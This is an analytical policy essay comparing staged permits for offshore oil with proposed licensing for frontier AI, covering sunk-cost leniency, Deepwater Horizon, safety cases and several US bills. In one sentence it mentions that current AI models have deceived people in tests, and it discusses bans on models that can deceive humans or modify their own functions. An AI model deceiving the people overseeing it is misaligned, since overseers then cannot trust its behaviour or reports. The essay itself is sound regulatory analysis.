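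The companies sued for their money back and won eight to one in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast, Inc. v. United States* (2000). The government argued that North Carolina's separate objection would have stopped the drilling anyway. The Court thought this irrelevant, because the companies wanted a refund rather than lost profits. They had paid for a timely decision under the agreed rules, and Congress had added a new requirement after the lease sale.

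Governments sometimes choose to pay companies to give up leases. In March 2026 the Interior Department agreed to end two offshore wind leases held by the French company TotalEnergies. The department would reimburse the $133 million and $795 million that TotalEnergies had paid for them, after the company invested a similar sum in American oil and gas (Interior Department, *Interior and TotalEnergies Agree to End Offshore Wind Projects*). The administration had already tried to halt construction of offshore wind farms, but judges overturned its orders (McDermott 2026, *Trump administration to pay French company $1B to walk away*). Some legal experts doubt that the department has the power to make such refunds.

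New Zealand's government planned to lift the country's ban on new offshore exploration and wanted companies to return. In March 2024, according to interest.co.nz, the resources minister, Shane Jones, asked officials about a bond that would compensate the industry if a future government restricted exploration again. Such a bond might well attract investment, but it would make a later parliament pay for closing an area, even at the stage when refusal normally costs least.

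### Why an honest regulator becomes more lenient

A late decision faces pressure from more than compensation. Suppose a regulator cares only about total welfare and lets a project continue if V − C − E is positive, where V is the project's value, C is the cost still to be spent, and E is the expected harm. Suppose also that an AI model is worth 10 and costs 8 in total, with 6 spent on training and 2 on preparing it for release.

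Before training, C is 8, so the regulator approves the project only if E is below 2. After training, C has fallen to 2, so the regulator approves release if E is below 8. The same rule therefore allows four times as much expected harm after training as before.

| Already spent | Still to spend (C) | Limit on expected harm (V − C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |

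The limit rises because the project's benefit can now be had for only the cost that remains. The regulator correctly ignores the 6 already spent, since no decision can recover it. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, which is the mistake of continuing with a project because one has already spent so much on it.

The limit always rises by the amount spent. It quadruples here only because the project was barely worthwhile to begin with. If the model were worth 20, the limit would rise by half, from 12 to 18.

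Compensation can raise the limit further. If refusing means refunding the developer's 6, and the government counts that payment as a loss, it will prefer release whenever 8 − E is greater than −6. It would then accept any expected harm below 14, which is more than the model is worth. A regulator that cared only about total welfare would ignore the refund, because the developer gains what the government loses, but a finance minister might count it.

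### Does better evidence make up for this?

A regulator knows much more after training, which is a good reason to have a later gate. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the expected harm is 1 and a 10% chance that it is 20, and that tests after training will reveal which. The average harm is 2.9, so a regulator that had to decide once, before training, would refuse. With a second gate, it can allow training and refuse release if the tests reveal the higher harm. Release then brings a net gain of 7 nine times in ten. The average gain is therefore 6.3, which exceeds the training cost of 6 and makes the project worth starting.

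But if the bad case is 7 instead of 20, the second gate doesn't stop the project. The tests show an expected harm of 7, which is below the new limit of 8, so the regulator approves. Nobody would have started the project knowing this, because it leaves society worse off by 5 overall. Better evidence changes the decision only if the expected harm exceeds the new limit, so a model with an expected harm between 2 and 8 is approved even when the tests work perfectly.

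Even a very large AI disaster can have an expected harm in that range if it is unlikely enough, because expected harm is probability multiplied by size. If the disaster would cost 700, the limit before training corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%, and the limit after training to about 1.1%. No test is likely to distinguish those two probabilities reliably. Training may also reveal that the model is more valuable than expected, which would raise the limit further, and the skills that make it valuable may also make it dangerous.

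### Keeping a later gate strict

A written statement that one approval creates no right to the next should reduce the government's legal exposure. Pac Rim's defeat suggests that promising nothing helps. Officials have to act consistently with the statement, because they can undermine it by encouraging a company to keep spending. The oil companies' refund also shows that a company with no right to approval may still have a right to a fair decision. The statement does not reduce the sunk-cost problem, since it changes neither the project's value nor the cost of finishing it.

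Such a statement may also discourage investment, as uncertain mining rights do. A developer that doubts it will get a release permit may train fewer models, or train them elsewhere.

Keeping early commitments small deals with the sunk cost more directly. If the regulator reviews the project after the developer has spent 1 rather than 6, the limit is only 3. This is one advantage of Norway's rule against building a platform before the ministry approves the development plan. The Environmental Protection Agency may also have found it easier to block the Pebble mine because most of the money had not yet been spent. Norway's ministry faces a harder choice over oil fields that are already producing. For AI, an early review would have to take place during training or after a smaller trial run, when the regulator would know less about the finished model.

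The regulator could also announce before training that it will refuse release if expected harm is 2 or more, and then apply that limit however much the developer has spent. If the tests then show a harm of 7, the regulator must refuse and give up a net gain of 1, which will look wasteful at the time.

The fixed limit helps by changing what developers do before the decision. Suppose a developer could spend an extra 1 on a safer design that cuts the expected harm from 7 to 1. If it expects a lenient decision, it has little reason to spend the money, and society ends up 5 worse off than if the project had never started. Under the fixed limit, the developer pays the extra 1 and gets its permit, and society breaks even.

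Fixed criteria also help the regulator in court, because a company can hardly claim surprise at failing a requirement it knew about before investing. The regulator would still need a power to refuse for unforeseen reasons, like the one in the American offshore rules. Those rules also limit what the government pays when it uses that power. The harder problem is enforcing the criteria when a finished and valuable model is waiting for release.

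## Why have fully permitted projects still ended in disaster?

A company can get every required approval and still have the kind of accident the approvals were supposed to prevent. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that had drilled it. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. BP had a lease, an approved exploration plan and a drilling permit. Four days before the blowout, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), the Interior Department agency that regulated offshore oil, had approved an unusual plan for sealing the well. The crew was carrying out a version of that plan when the well blew out.

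President Obama appointed the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling to investigate. In *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, the commission called a failure of industry management the clear root cause. It also criticised the government for failing to provide effective oversight.

### The companies' mistakes

Drillers fill a well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight balances the pressure of the oil and gas below. BP had found oil and wanted to seal the well until it was ready to produce. Its contractor Halliburton pumped cement to the bottom. The crew then began replacing the mud with much lighter seawater, relying on the cement to hold back the oil, but the cement had failed.

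Three of Halliburton's laboratory tests had suggested that the cement mixture was unstable, and the company may not have had the result of a fourth, more favourable test before it pumped the cement.

The crew also had a chance to discover the problem. In a negative-pressure test, workers lower the pressure inside a well and check that nothing flows in. The readings repeatedly showed that something was flowing in, but BP's supervisors on the rig accepted a crew member's theory that the pressure had a harmless cause. After the accident, one supervisor emailed the theory to BP's vice-president for drilling, who replied with several hundred question marks. According to the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), the vice-president had been visiting the rig during the test, but apparently nobody asked him about it.

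Transocean, which owned the rig, had come close to the same accident in the North Sea four months earlier. There too, a barrier passed its test and then failed while the crew was replacing mud with seawater, but they closed the well in time. Transocean wrote up the lessons but didn't get them to the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

The commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk at Macondo when a safer alternative was available. At least seven of them saved time. The commission couldn't determine whether anyone had knowingly accepted more danger to save money.

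### What each approval examined

Macondo was still in exploration, the third of the four stages of an American offshore project. By then, the MMS had considered the environmental effects four times, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill*. It prepared two full impact statements and one shorter assessment, then used a categorical exclusion, which exempts activities that normally have little effect. Lopez, in *Ecology Law Quarterly*, matches each review to a decision.

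| Decision | What the MMS reviewed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year leasing programme | A full impact statement covering federal waters nationally | Any serious analysis of a very large spill |
| Lease sale | A full impact statement for a group of Gulf sales, and a shorter assessment for this one | The same, and any particular well |
| Exploration plan and its revision | BP's plan, with no new environmental study | What a blowout at this well might do |
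| Drilling permits | The basic design of the well | BP's predictions of deep pressures, and tests of the cement |
| Change to the sealing plan | A short list of steps | Whether the well should depend on a single barrier |

The White House used Macondo as its case study in the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Report Reviewing MMS OCS NEPA Implementation*. Legal Planet's *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (2010) summarises the result. The MMS made a cursory, over-optimistic analysis of oil spills at the first two stages and then exempted the exploration plan. Meanwhile BP had written a separate spill response plan that considered a much larger disaster. (BP's plan also listed walruses among the wildlife to protect in the Gulf of Mexico, where there are none, so it is doubtful that anyone at the MMS read it closely.)

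The law gave the MMS 30 days to decide on an exploration plan once the company had submitted a complete one. That is too short to prepare a full impact statement, but it doesn't fully explain the exemption, because from August 2010 the department prepared shorter assessments for new exploration plans under the same limit. Shell's was the first deepwater plan to go through this review, and officials approved it after finding no significant effect (Interior Department, *Interior Approves First Gulf of Mexico Deepwater Exploration Plan*).

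Staged approval made the gap easier to overlook. Officials had no specific well to study at the leasing stage, and at the exploration stage they could assume that the earlier studies had covered the subject. Norway's ministry made a similar mistake over the emissions from burning oil.

### One engineer and several hundred permits

A single engineer in the MMS's New Orleans district reviewed several hundred drilling permits a year. At 300 a year, that is more than one every working day. The MMS approved three applications that BP submitted on 14 and 15 April, despite obvious mistakes in them. One gave inconsistent sizes for the same steel pipe, and all three stated less than half the cement that BP meant to use.

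The next day, BP asked to put a cement plug 3,000 feet below the seabed, although the rules normally allowed no more than 1,000. A deeper plug meant removing more mud first. BP gave its reasons in 40 words, and the MMS approved the request in less than 90 minutes. The official responsible had spoken to BP and found its explanation persuasive. He told the chief counsel's team that he had no training in the equipment involved.

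Inspectors had visited the rig on 1 April but didn't report that the blowout preventer, a stack of valves meant to seal the well in an emergency, was long overdue for recertification. Their checklist didn't cover recertification. The rules required the company to take the preventer apart and inspect it every three to five years, but some parts had last been certified in 2000.

More staff might have caught some of these errors, but the MMS did not require a negative-pressure test, nor did it require BP to test the cement or report the results. Even an engineer with plenty of time could have confirmed that BP met the rules and approved the well. The chief counsel's team concluded that putting more inspectors on the rig would not have prevented the blowout. That is probably true of inspectors with checklists, but a well-trained official who asked what would happen if the cement failed, and had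 the power to insist on a second barrier, might have made a difference.

Some MMS officials noticed risky features in the well's design but kept quiet because they saw their job as checking compliance. One worried that he might be held responsible if he recommended a design that later caused trouble. A company can blame regulators for a failed project if they helped design it, but regulators who only check compliance may approve a project they privately think is unwise.

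### Safety rules from the industry

In 1991 the MMS proposed requiring offshore companies to run formal safety management programmes to analyse hazards, control changes to procedures and keep equipment sound. Some companies asked it to wait for a voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association. The MMS waited, helped to develop the standard, and then encouraged companies to follow it.

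The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes the delay in making safety management programmes compulsory. The standard for these programmes mostly said what companies "should" do rather than what they "shall" do. In 2006 the MMS published a study of 310 incidents, most of which involved weaknesses in four parts of safety management that the standard covered. When the agency again considered making the programmes compulsory, an industry committee that included BP compared the proposal to a hurricane, saying both were "disruptive to operations" and costly to recover from. The government made the programmes compulsory in October 2010, six months after the blowout.

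Regulators have good reason to borrow standards from industry, whose engineers usually know the equipment best. The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) notes that American offshore rules incorporate more than 125 outside standards, too many for an agency of modest size to write itself. But companies write such standards by consensus, so the least ambitious companies can weaken them for everyone. The regulator needs enough expertise to recognise when a standard is too weak.

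### Selling leases and policing safety

From its creation in 1982, the MMS collected the government's offshore oil revenue and regulated the companies that paid it. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the commission's finding that the agency had a "built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". Harvard EELP's *Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later* (2020) adds that the agency lacked money and technical expertise throughout its history.

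People often call this regulatory capture, meaning that an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Before the blowout, investigators had also reported that some MMS officials had affairs with people from the oil industry. But the chief counsel's team found no evidence that ethical lapses helped to cause the accident. The official who allowed the deep plug at Macondo seems to have decided honestly, based on what BP told him. Besides the MMS, the commission blamed companies, members of Congress and several administrations for opposing or failing to support stronger regulation and the money to carry it out.

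The Interior Department broke up the MMS after the spill. A new revenue office took over revenue collection in October 2010. A year later, the department split the remaining work between the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing and environmental studies, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which handled safety. The government tightened the rules for well design, cement and blowout preventers, and began requiring negative-pressure tests.

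In 2016, after the agencies were separated, the Chemical Safety Board concluded that the new rules were still inadequate to prevent major accidents. The rules set no general duty to keep reducing risk, and audits suggested that many companies in the Gulf still aimed for minimal compliance. The Board also thought the safety bureau had too few staff and workers had too little say.

The split lasted less than fifteen years. On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration, while keeping revenue collection separate. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* argues that the two bureaus duplicated each other's work, that the post-2010 safety rules remain in force, and that investigators had mainly blamed the disaster on the companies rather than the structure of the MMS.

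The last point is true but incomplete, since the commission also found serious failures in regulation. Keeping revenue separate removes one conflict, but another remains because the same director must now speed up leasing and decide when safety inspectors should stop work. The order gives the administration's "energy dominance" priorities as a reason for the merger. Former investigators have warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*).

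The administration also proposed to cut the two bureaus' combined staff by 20%, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, on Representative Jared Huffman's website. In August, the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, announced he was leaving for Halliburton, which had cemented the Macondo well (Patteson 2026, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*). Officials who hope for such jobs have a reason not to annoy future employers, though Giacona's move doesn't show that he favoured the industry while in office. An agency that keeps losing experts to better-paid work may also struggle to question the companies.

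### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea and killed 167 people. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and loosely covered the opening. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil for a time, which fed the fire, and then the gas pipelines burst.

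Piper Alpha had a permit system of its own, in which workers filled in forms before maintenance so that nobody would use unsafe equipment. The night shift never found the form for a valve that had been removed. A government inspector had visited the platform the month before the disaster without discovering how badly the system worked.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, wanted to change both the regulator and its method. The Department of Energy had been responsible for both promoting oil production and overseeing offshore safety. In 1991 the government moved safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no stake in oil production. The following year, the government began requiring a safety case for every offshore installation.

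### How an offshore safety case works

In a safety case, the company has to identify what could cause a major accident on its installation, estimate the risks and explain how it will control them. The regulator doesn't give the company a complete list of equipment to install. Under Britain's current rules, which date from 2015, the operator of a new production platform first notifies the regulator of the design, then submits the safety case at least six months before production is due to start. The owner of a mobile drilling rig normally submits one at least three months before bringing the rig into British waters.

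Specialists in subjects such as wells, fire and structures assess the case and question the company, which often has to revise the case. The company can't operate until the regulator accepts it, and commits an offence if it later departs from the procedures in the case. Independent engineers check the equipment that safety most depends on. The operator also sends the regulator details of each new well, normally 21 days ahead, and reports weekly while it drills.

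After the case is accepted, the company must get approval for any major change to it and review the whole document at least every five years. It must also consult the workers' elected safety representatives.

The law requires companies to reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable". In Britain, this means they must pay for a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 100 people work on a platform, and each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion that kills them all. Over 20 years, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. A stronger firewall that halves the risk saves an expected 0.1 lives, which is worth £200,000 if we value a life at £2 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than six times the benefit, the company must build the firewall if it costs £1.2 million or less.

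If the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 1,000, the limit rises to £12 million. The company makes the first estimate of that chance, and often knows much more about the platform than the regulator. The quality of a safety case therefore depends on how well the regulator can challenge its numbers.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Some evidence is encouraging. The number of more serious oil and gas leaks reported on British installations roughly halved between the mid-1990s and about 2010. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European ones, although many of the same companies worked in both.

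Neither comparison isolates the effect of safety cases. Britain changed its regulator, its rules and the role of its workers at about the same time, while technology improved and many oil fields declined. Ordinary workplace death rates are also a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe. The Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that made a worker miss a day of work, and the chief counsel's team found that BP measured personal injuries much better than the risk of a blowout.

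Disasters are too rare to settle the question. If one country averages one catastrophic blowout in every 10,000 wells and another averages one in every 20,000, then after 5,000 wells each, the first has a 61% chance of having had none and the second a 78% chance, so a record with no blowouts would barely distinguish them.

Safety cases haven't prevented every dangerous failure. Transocean's near miss happened in the North Sea, where they were required. Australia required them too when its Montara well blew out in 2009, although a different authority had approved the well's construction. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly a hundred British installations, all of which needed accepted safety cases, and often found safety-critical equipment in poor condition.

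The clearest example of a useless safety case is the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod patrol aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the safety case rested on the assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The safety case was prepared largely as paperwork and missed the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. BP's supervisors made a similar mistake when they assumed that the cement was sound and looked for ways to explain the test results.

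A regulator can reduce this danger by looking for evidence that would prove the company wrong and checking whether people on the installation do what the document describes. This takes a lot of skilled work. The National Academies warn that reviewing companies' safety plans before work starts, as North Sea regulators do, can heavily burden the regulator. American regulators avoid much of that burden by not requiring such a review of safety management plans, but they may then discover a bad plan only in an audit held every three years, or after an accident.

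## What separate permits for training, scaling and deployment have been proposed?

None of the main proposals for regulating frontier AI includes a separate permit for each of training, scaling and deployment. Several would require approval before a large training run and again before release, but most treat scaling as a condition of another permit or leave it out. Only one bill now before the US Congress would make a developer wait for the government to approve a model.

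A permit scheme also needs a rule for what happens when the regulator doesn't answer. Treating silence as refusal means an understaffed regulator holds up everybody, while treating it as approval lets dangerous products through. American drug law has tried both, and *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) covers part of this history. After an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to reject a new drug as unsafe. If the agency missed the deadline, the company could start selling. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, began telling the company behind thalidomide, a sedative that turned out to cause severe birth defects, that its application was incomplete. Each notice restarted the 60 days. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for explicit approval.

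### The first designs

In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues suggested licensing "the deployment and potentially the development of frontier AI". They didn't propose a permit for scaling, but they wanted developers to avoid large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next. People's experience with one model is a reasonable guide to the dangers of the next only if the new model isn't much more capable.

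They also wanted to match the release decision to the risk. A developer might release a model freely, release it with safeguards (such as further training to refuse risky requests), or not release it at all. A regulator with these options would need to refuse release less often than one that could only approve or reject it.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides AI development into three stages that a government could license: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would get a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would get one to train a model in an approved data centre, then need another to offer the finished model to customers. Each licence could carry its own conditions on security and testing. Scaling would come under the training licence, which would require tests at regular intervals.

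Smith also considered simpler structures. A developer might get one licence before starting and keep it by meeting requirements throughout. Or it might need a licence only at deployment, which the regulator would grant only if the developer had trained the model safely. The second version is cheap to run and gives a company that wants to sell its model a strong reason to train it safely. But a check made only at release misses in-house use and any theft before then.

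Smith found no obvious agency to house the licensing body. The Commerce Department had experience with export controls and AI standards, while the Energy Department had the national laboratories, large computers and a long record of guarding nuclear secrets. The third option was a new agency. Smith thought speed might be the most important quality in an AI regulator. Fast decisions are of little use without expertise, though, and at Macondo an official approved BP's deep cement plug in less than 90 minutes.

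### A scheme based on aircraft certification

Salvador proposed the most detailed early scheme, modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new types of aircraft. It would apply to any model whose planned training compute exceeded a high threshold, and it has two main gates.

Before training, the developer would need a Training Authorization. This would record the model's details, a timetable, estimates of how its capabilities should develop, and checks that the agreed safety and security measures were in place. The regulator would then monitor the training. Meanwhile, the regulator and developer would write a "certification basis", a list of requirements the model must meet before release, along with a plan of experiments to test each one. The regulator would set the requirements, and the developer would design the experiments. One requirement might be that the model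 gives a novice no real help in making a nerve agent, and the experiment might compare novices who use the model with novices who use only a search engine.

After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a deployment card stating how the developer could legally release the model and what it had to keep doing afterwards. The developer couldn't train or release the model without the regulator's explicit approval.

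Writing down the release requirements before the final results arrive should help keep them strict. But the developer and the regulator would write them during training, when the developer has already committed much of the money, so the regulator should publish at least the most important ones before the run begins. The regulator should also be ready to replace the developer's experiments with its own, since BP showed how readily a company can explain away a bad test result.

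Salvador supports the aviation model by citing its safety record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with over ten million flights a year. That figure excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing. Certification has probably helped make flying very safe, but it failed badly when the regulator relied too much on the manufacturer.

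The scheme has no separate gate for scaling. The closest thing is Salvador's advice to estimate a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training and see how predictable they are. If a model turned out much more capable than the Training Authorization had forecast, a regulator would have an obvious reason to pause and reassess. Salvador also lists problems that any such scheme would face, including companies secretly using unapproved models in-house and a compute threshold that covers many harmless models.

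### Why drug approval is hard to copy

Carpenter and Ezell found that frontier AI lacks much of what makes approval work for medicines. A drug regulator approves a particular molecule, which stays the same after approval. It knows which companies are developing drugs and can see when they run trials. It has a fair idea of what might go wrong, such as liver damage, and can measure how often it happens. A company would also struggle to sell a secret drug widely, because insurers and doctors deal in recognised products.

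An AI product is hard to define because developers change their models after release and other companies build on them. Responsibility for a harmful result may therefore be spread across several firms. Nobody can give a reliable probability for some of the worst outcomes. Harm may also spread from one system or user to others, whereas a bad pill mostly harms the person who takes it.

Carpenter and Ezell describe two useful incentives. A regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would demand of itself, so companies run more tests. A company that expects to submit many products to the same regulator also has reason to maintain a good reputation with it. The second incentive ought to be strong in frontier AI, where a leading developer may release several models a year. It would be weaker for a company that thought its next model would be so powerful that later approvals hardly mattered.

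They advise learning from other forms of AI regulation and from better tests before copying the FDA. That is sensible if serious accidents are still some way off, but if they are close, a government may have to start with a crude approval process and improve it.

### ControlAI's three licences

Licensing data centres, as Smith suggested, would make secret training harder, because someone besides the developer would have to report it. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* builds on the same idea. The campaign group would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three licences:

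- A training licence, for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer would submit plans for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down.
- A compute licence, for data centres and cloud companies with more than 10^17 operations a second. They would track their hardware and check who their customers were.
- An application licence, for companies building on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the application significantly raised the model's capabilities.

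A hundred chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would be enough to trigger the compute licence. Even if they ran perfectly, those chips would need more than three years to perform the 10^25 operations that trigger a training licence. The low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid notice by splitting a run among many small data centres, but it would also put many businesses that will never train a frontier model through the licensing process.

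The application licence comes closest to a permit for scaling, because it separates changes that make a model more capable from changes that don't. Somebody has to decide which changes are significant before the rest can get automatic approval. The company making a change will usually know the most about it and will also benefit from calling it minor.

ControlAI would also ban some practices outright, such as using AI to develop or improve other AI. Regulators could revoke the licences of a company that did this and delete its systems. Frontier companies already use their own models for AI research, so the regulator would have to stop a good deal of current practice as soon as it began work.

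### A pause, then charters and approvals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The second is a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Today's best models arguably come close to the first definition already, so the bill, read strictly, might ban products people now use at work.

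The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would immediately halt development of models trained with 10^25 operations or more. Development could resume once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Any company that builds or sells advanced AI would then need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

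The bill therefore covers companies through the charter and individual models through approval before release. Its requirement before training is less definite, because companies would have to submit a plan but not necessarily have it approved, so much would depend on the department's rules. For scaling, the bill would ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A flat ban leaves no room for a permit with conditions, and current models have already deceived people in tests.

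Without a decision from the department, a developer could never proceed. A president who disliked the department could leave it half-staffed, and the pause would continue. The International Seabed Authority's two-year rule instead requires the regulator to consider an application even if it hasn't finished its rules. A similar deadline would be dangerous for AI if it ended in automatic approval, but a pause with no deadline gives officials little reason to finish their work.

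Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." In September, Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposes tighter controls. If the bill has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

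### Compulsory testing without a veto

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days of the Act becoming law. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, possibly including a model's weights and training data. A developer that didn't comply couldn't release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

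This resembles a deployment permit, except that the department has no stated power to refuse release because a model did badly. The department tests the model, gives the developer a report and recommends ways to contain the risks. The bill sets no deadline for the report and doesn't say that a developer must wait for it. A company that cooperated fully could therefore argue that it was free to release its model during the tests, or after the model had failed them. The department could reply that a company hasn't "participated" in a test until the test is finished. Congress would do well to settle this in the bill's text.

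The bill bars only release outside the company, so a developer could keep using a dangerous model in-house. The bill is best understood as preparation for a permit scheme. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing. It would also develop options for stopping superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

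Senator Marsha Blackburn has included almost the same programme in a much broader AI bill. According to her office's summary, developers could not deploy an advanced system until they had complied with the programme's requirements. A weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, sets no requirements that developers must meet before deployment. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely.

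### Emergency orders instead of permits

The FRONTIER Act (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let developers train and release models without asking anyone. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is its other main backer. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (The July text prints the figure as "10✖26", which is only 260, but the meaning is clear.)

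A large developer would need an up-to-date disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would give little more than the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials would have no stated power to reject a complete one. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, a small amount for a company of this size. The developer would also have to publish a report on its risk assessments before or when it releases a model.

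The bill would license only evaluators. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The evaluator would report at least every six months and would have to examine the company's internal use of its models as well as its releases. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

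The evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is lenient for a finished model because it ignores what the model cost. The model in the earlier example was worth 10 and cost 8, so a regulator deciding before training would accept an expected harm of up to 2, while the evaluator would accept any expected harm below 10.

The bill's real power to stop a model lies in emergency orders. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in certain kinds of incident. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it. The procedure has several steps:

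1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company a chance to respond and fix the problem. In a real emergency, that chance can come afterwards.
2. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
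4. The final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order said otherwise, later models trained largely on the model's outputs. This is a sensible way to stop a developer from avoiding an order by changing the model slightly. But the government would have to prove its case again every 90 days, whereas under a permit scheme the company would have to prove its case again when the permit expired. If the government were slow or distracted, the company could carry on.

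The bill does little about scaling. It counts later fine-tuning towards the compute threshold, which would catch a developer that tried to stay below the threshold by training in instalments. A significant change in how a company deploys a model would require a new risk report but not approval. The Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, which seems backwards if better algorithms will soon produce dangerous models with less compute. The bill would also apparently stop states from requiring developers to get approval on grounds of catastrophic risk, so it would rule out such state permits without creating a federal one.

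### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had been circulating in Congress. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) describes the bill's main provisions. Developers would pay evaluators registered with the Commerce Department to assess them and their models periodically. After finishing an assessment, an evaluator would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. If Commerce officials then wanted to halt the release or use of the model, they would have to seek an order from a federal court.

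The threshold for action, which received most of the press coverage, uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act. The important difference is who can stop a model. Under the House bill, the Secretary can do so without going to court, normally after giving the company a chance to respond, and any formal hearing comes later. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce must first persuade a judge, and the model stays in use in the meantime. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, so the delay might be short, but officials would need evidence good enough for a court when they may have little more than an evaluator's report.

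Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. The draft would prevent other parts of the federal government from suspending a model under the framework. That worry is fair, but it applies to both texts, because the House bill has a similar clause on imminent catastrophic risk that expressly binds the President.

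An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft bill contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company promised to revise part of the bill after criticism.

The proposals compare as follows.

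| Proposal | Before training | Before scaling | Before release | Who decides | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | Licences for the data centre and for development | Tests during training | Deployment licence | Commerce, Energy or a new agency | Left open |
| Salvador | Training Authorization | Monitoring against a forecast | Certification against a list of requirements | An AI regulator | The company waits |
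| ControlAI | Training and compute licences | Application licence for significant upgrades | Application licence for products built on the model | National AI regulator | The company waits, except for minor changes |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Company charter and a submitted plan | Ban on certain dangerous traits | Approval | New federal department | The company waits |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | None | None | Participation in testing | Energy Department, with no stated veto | A company that has cooperated can probably release |
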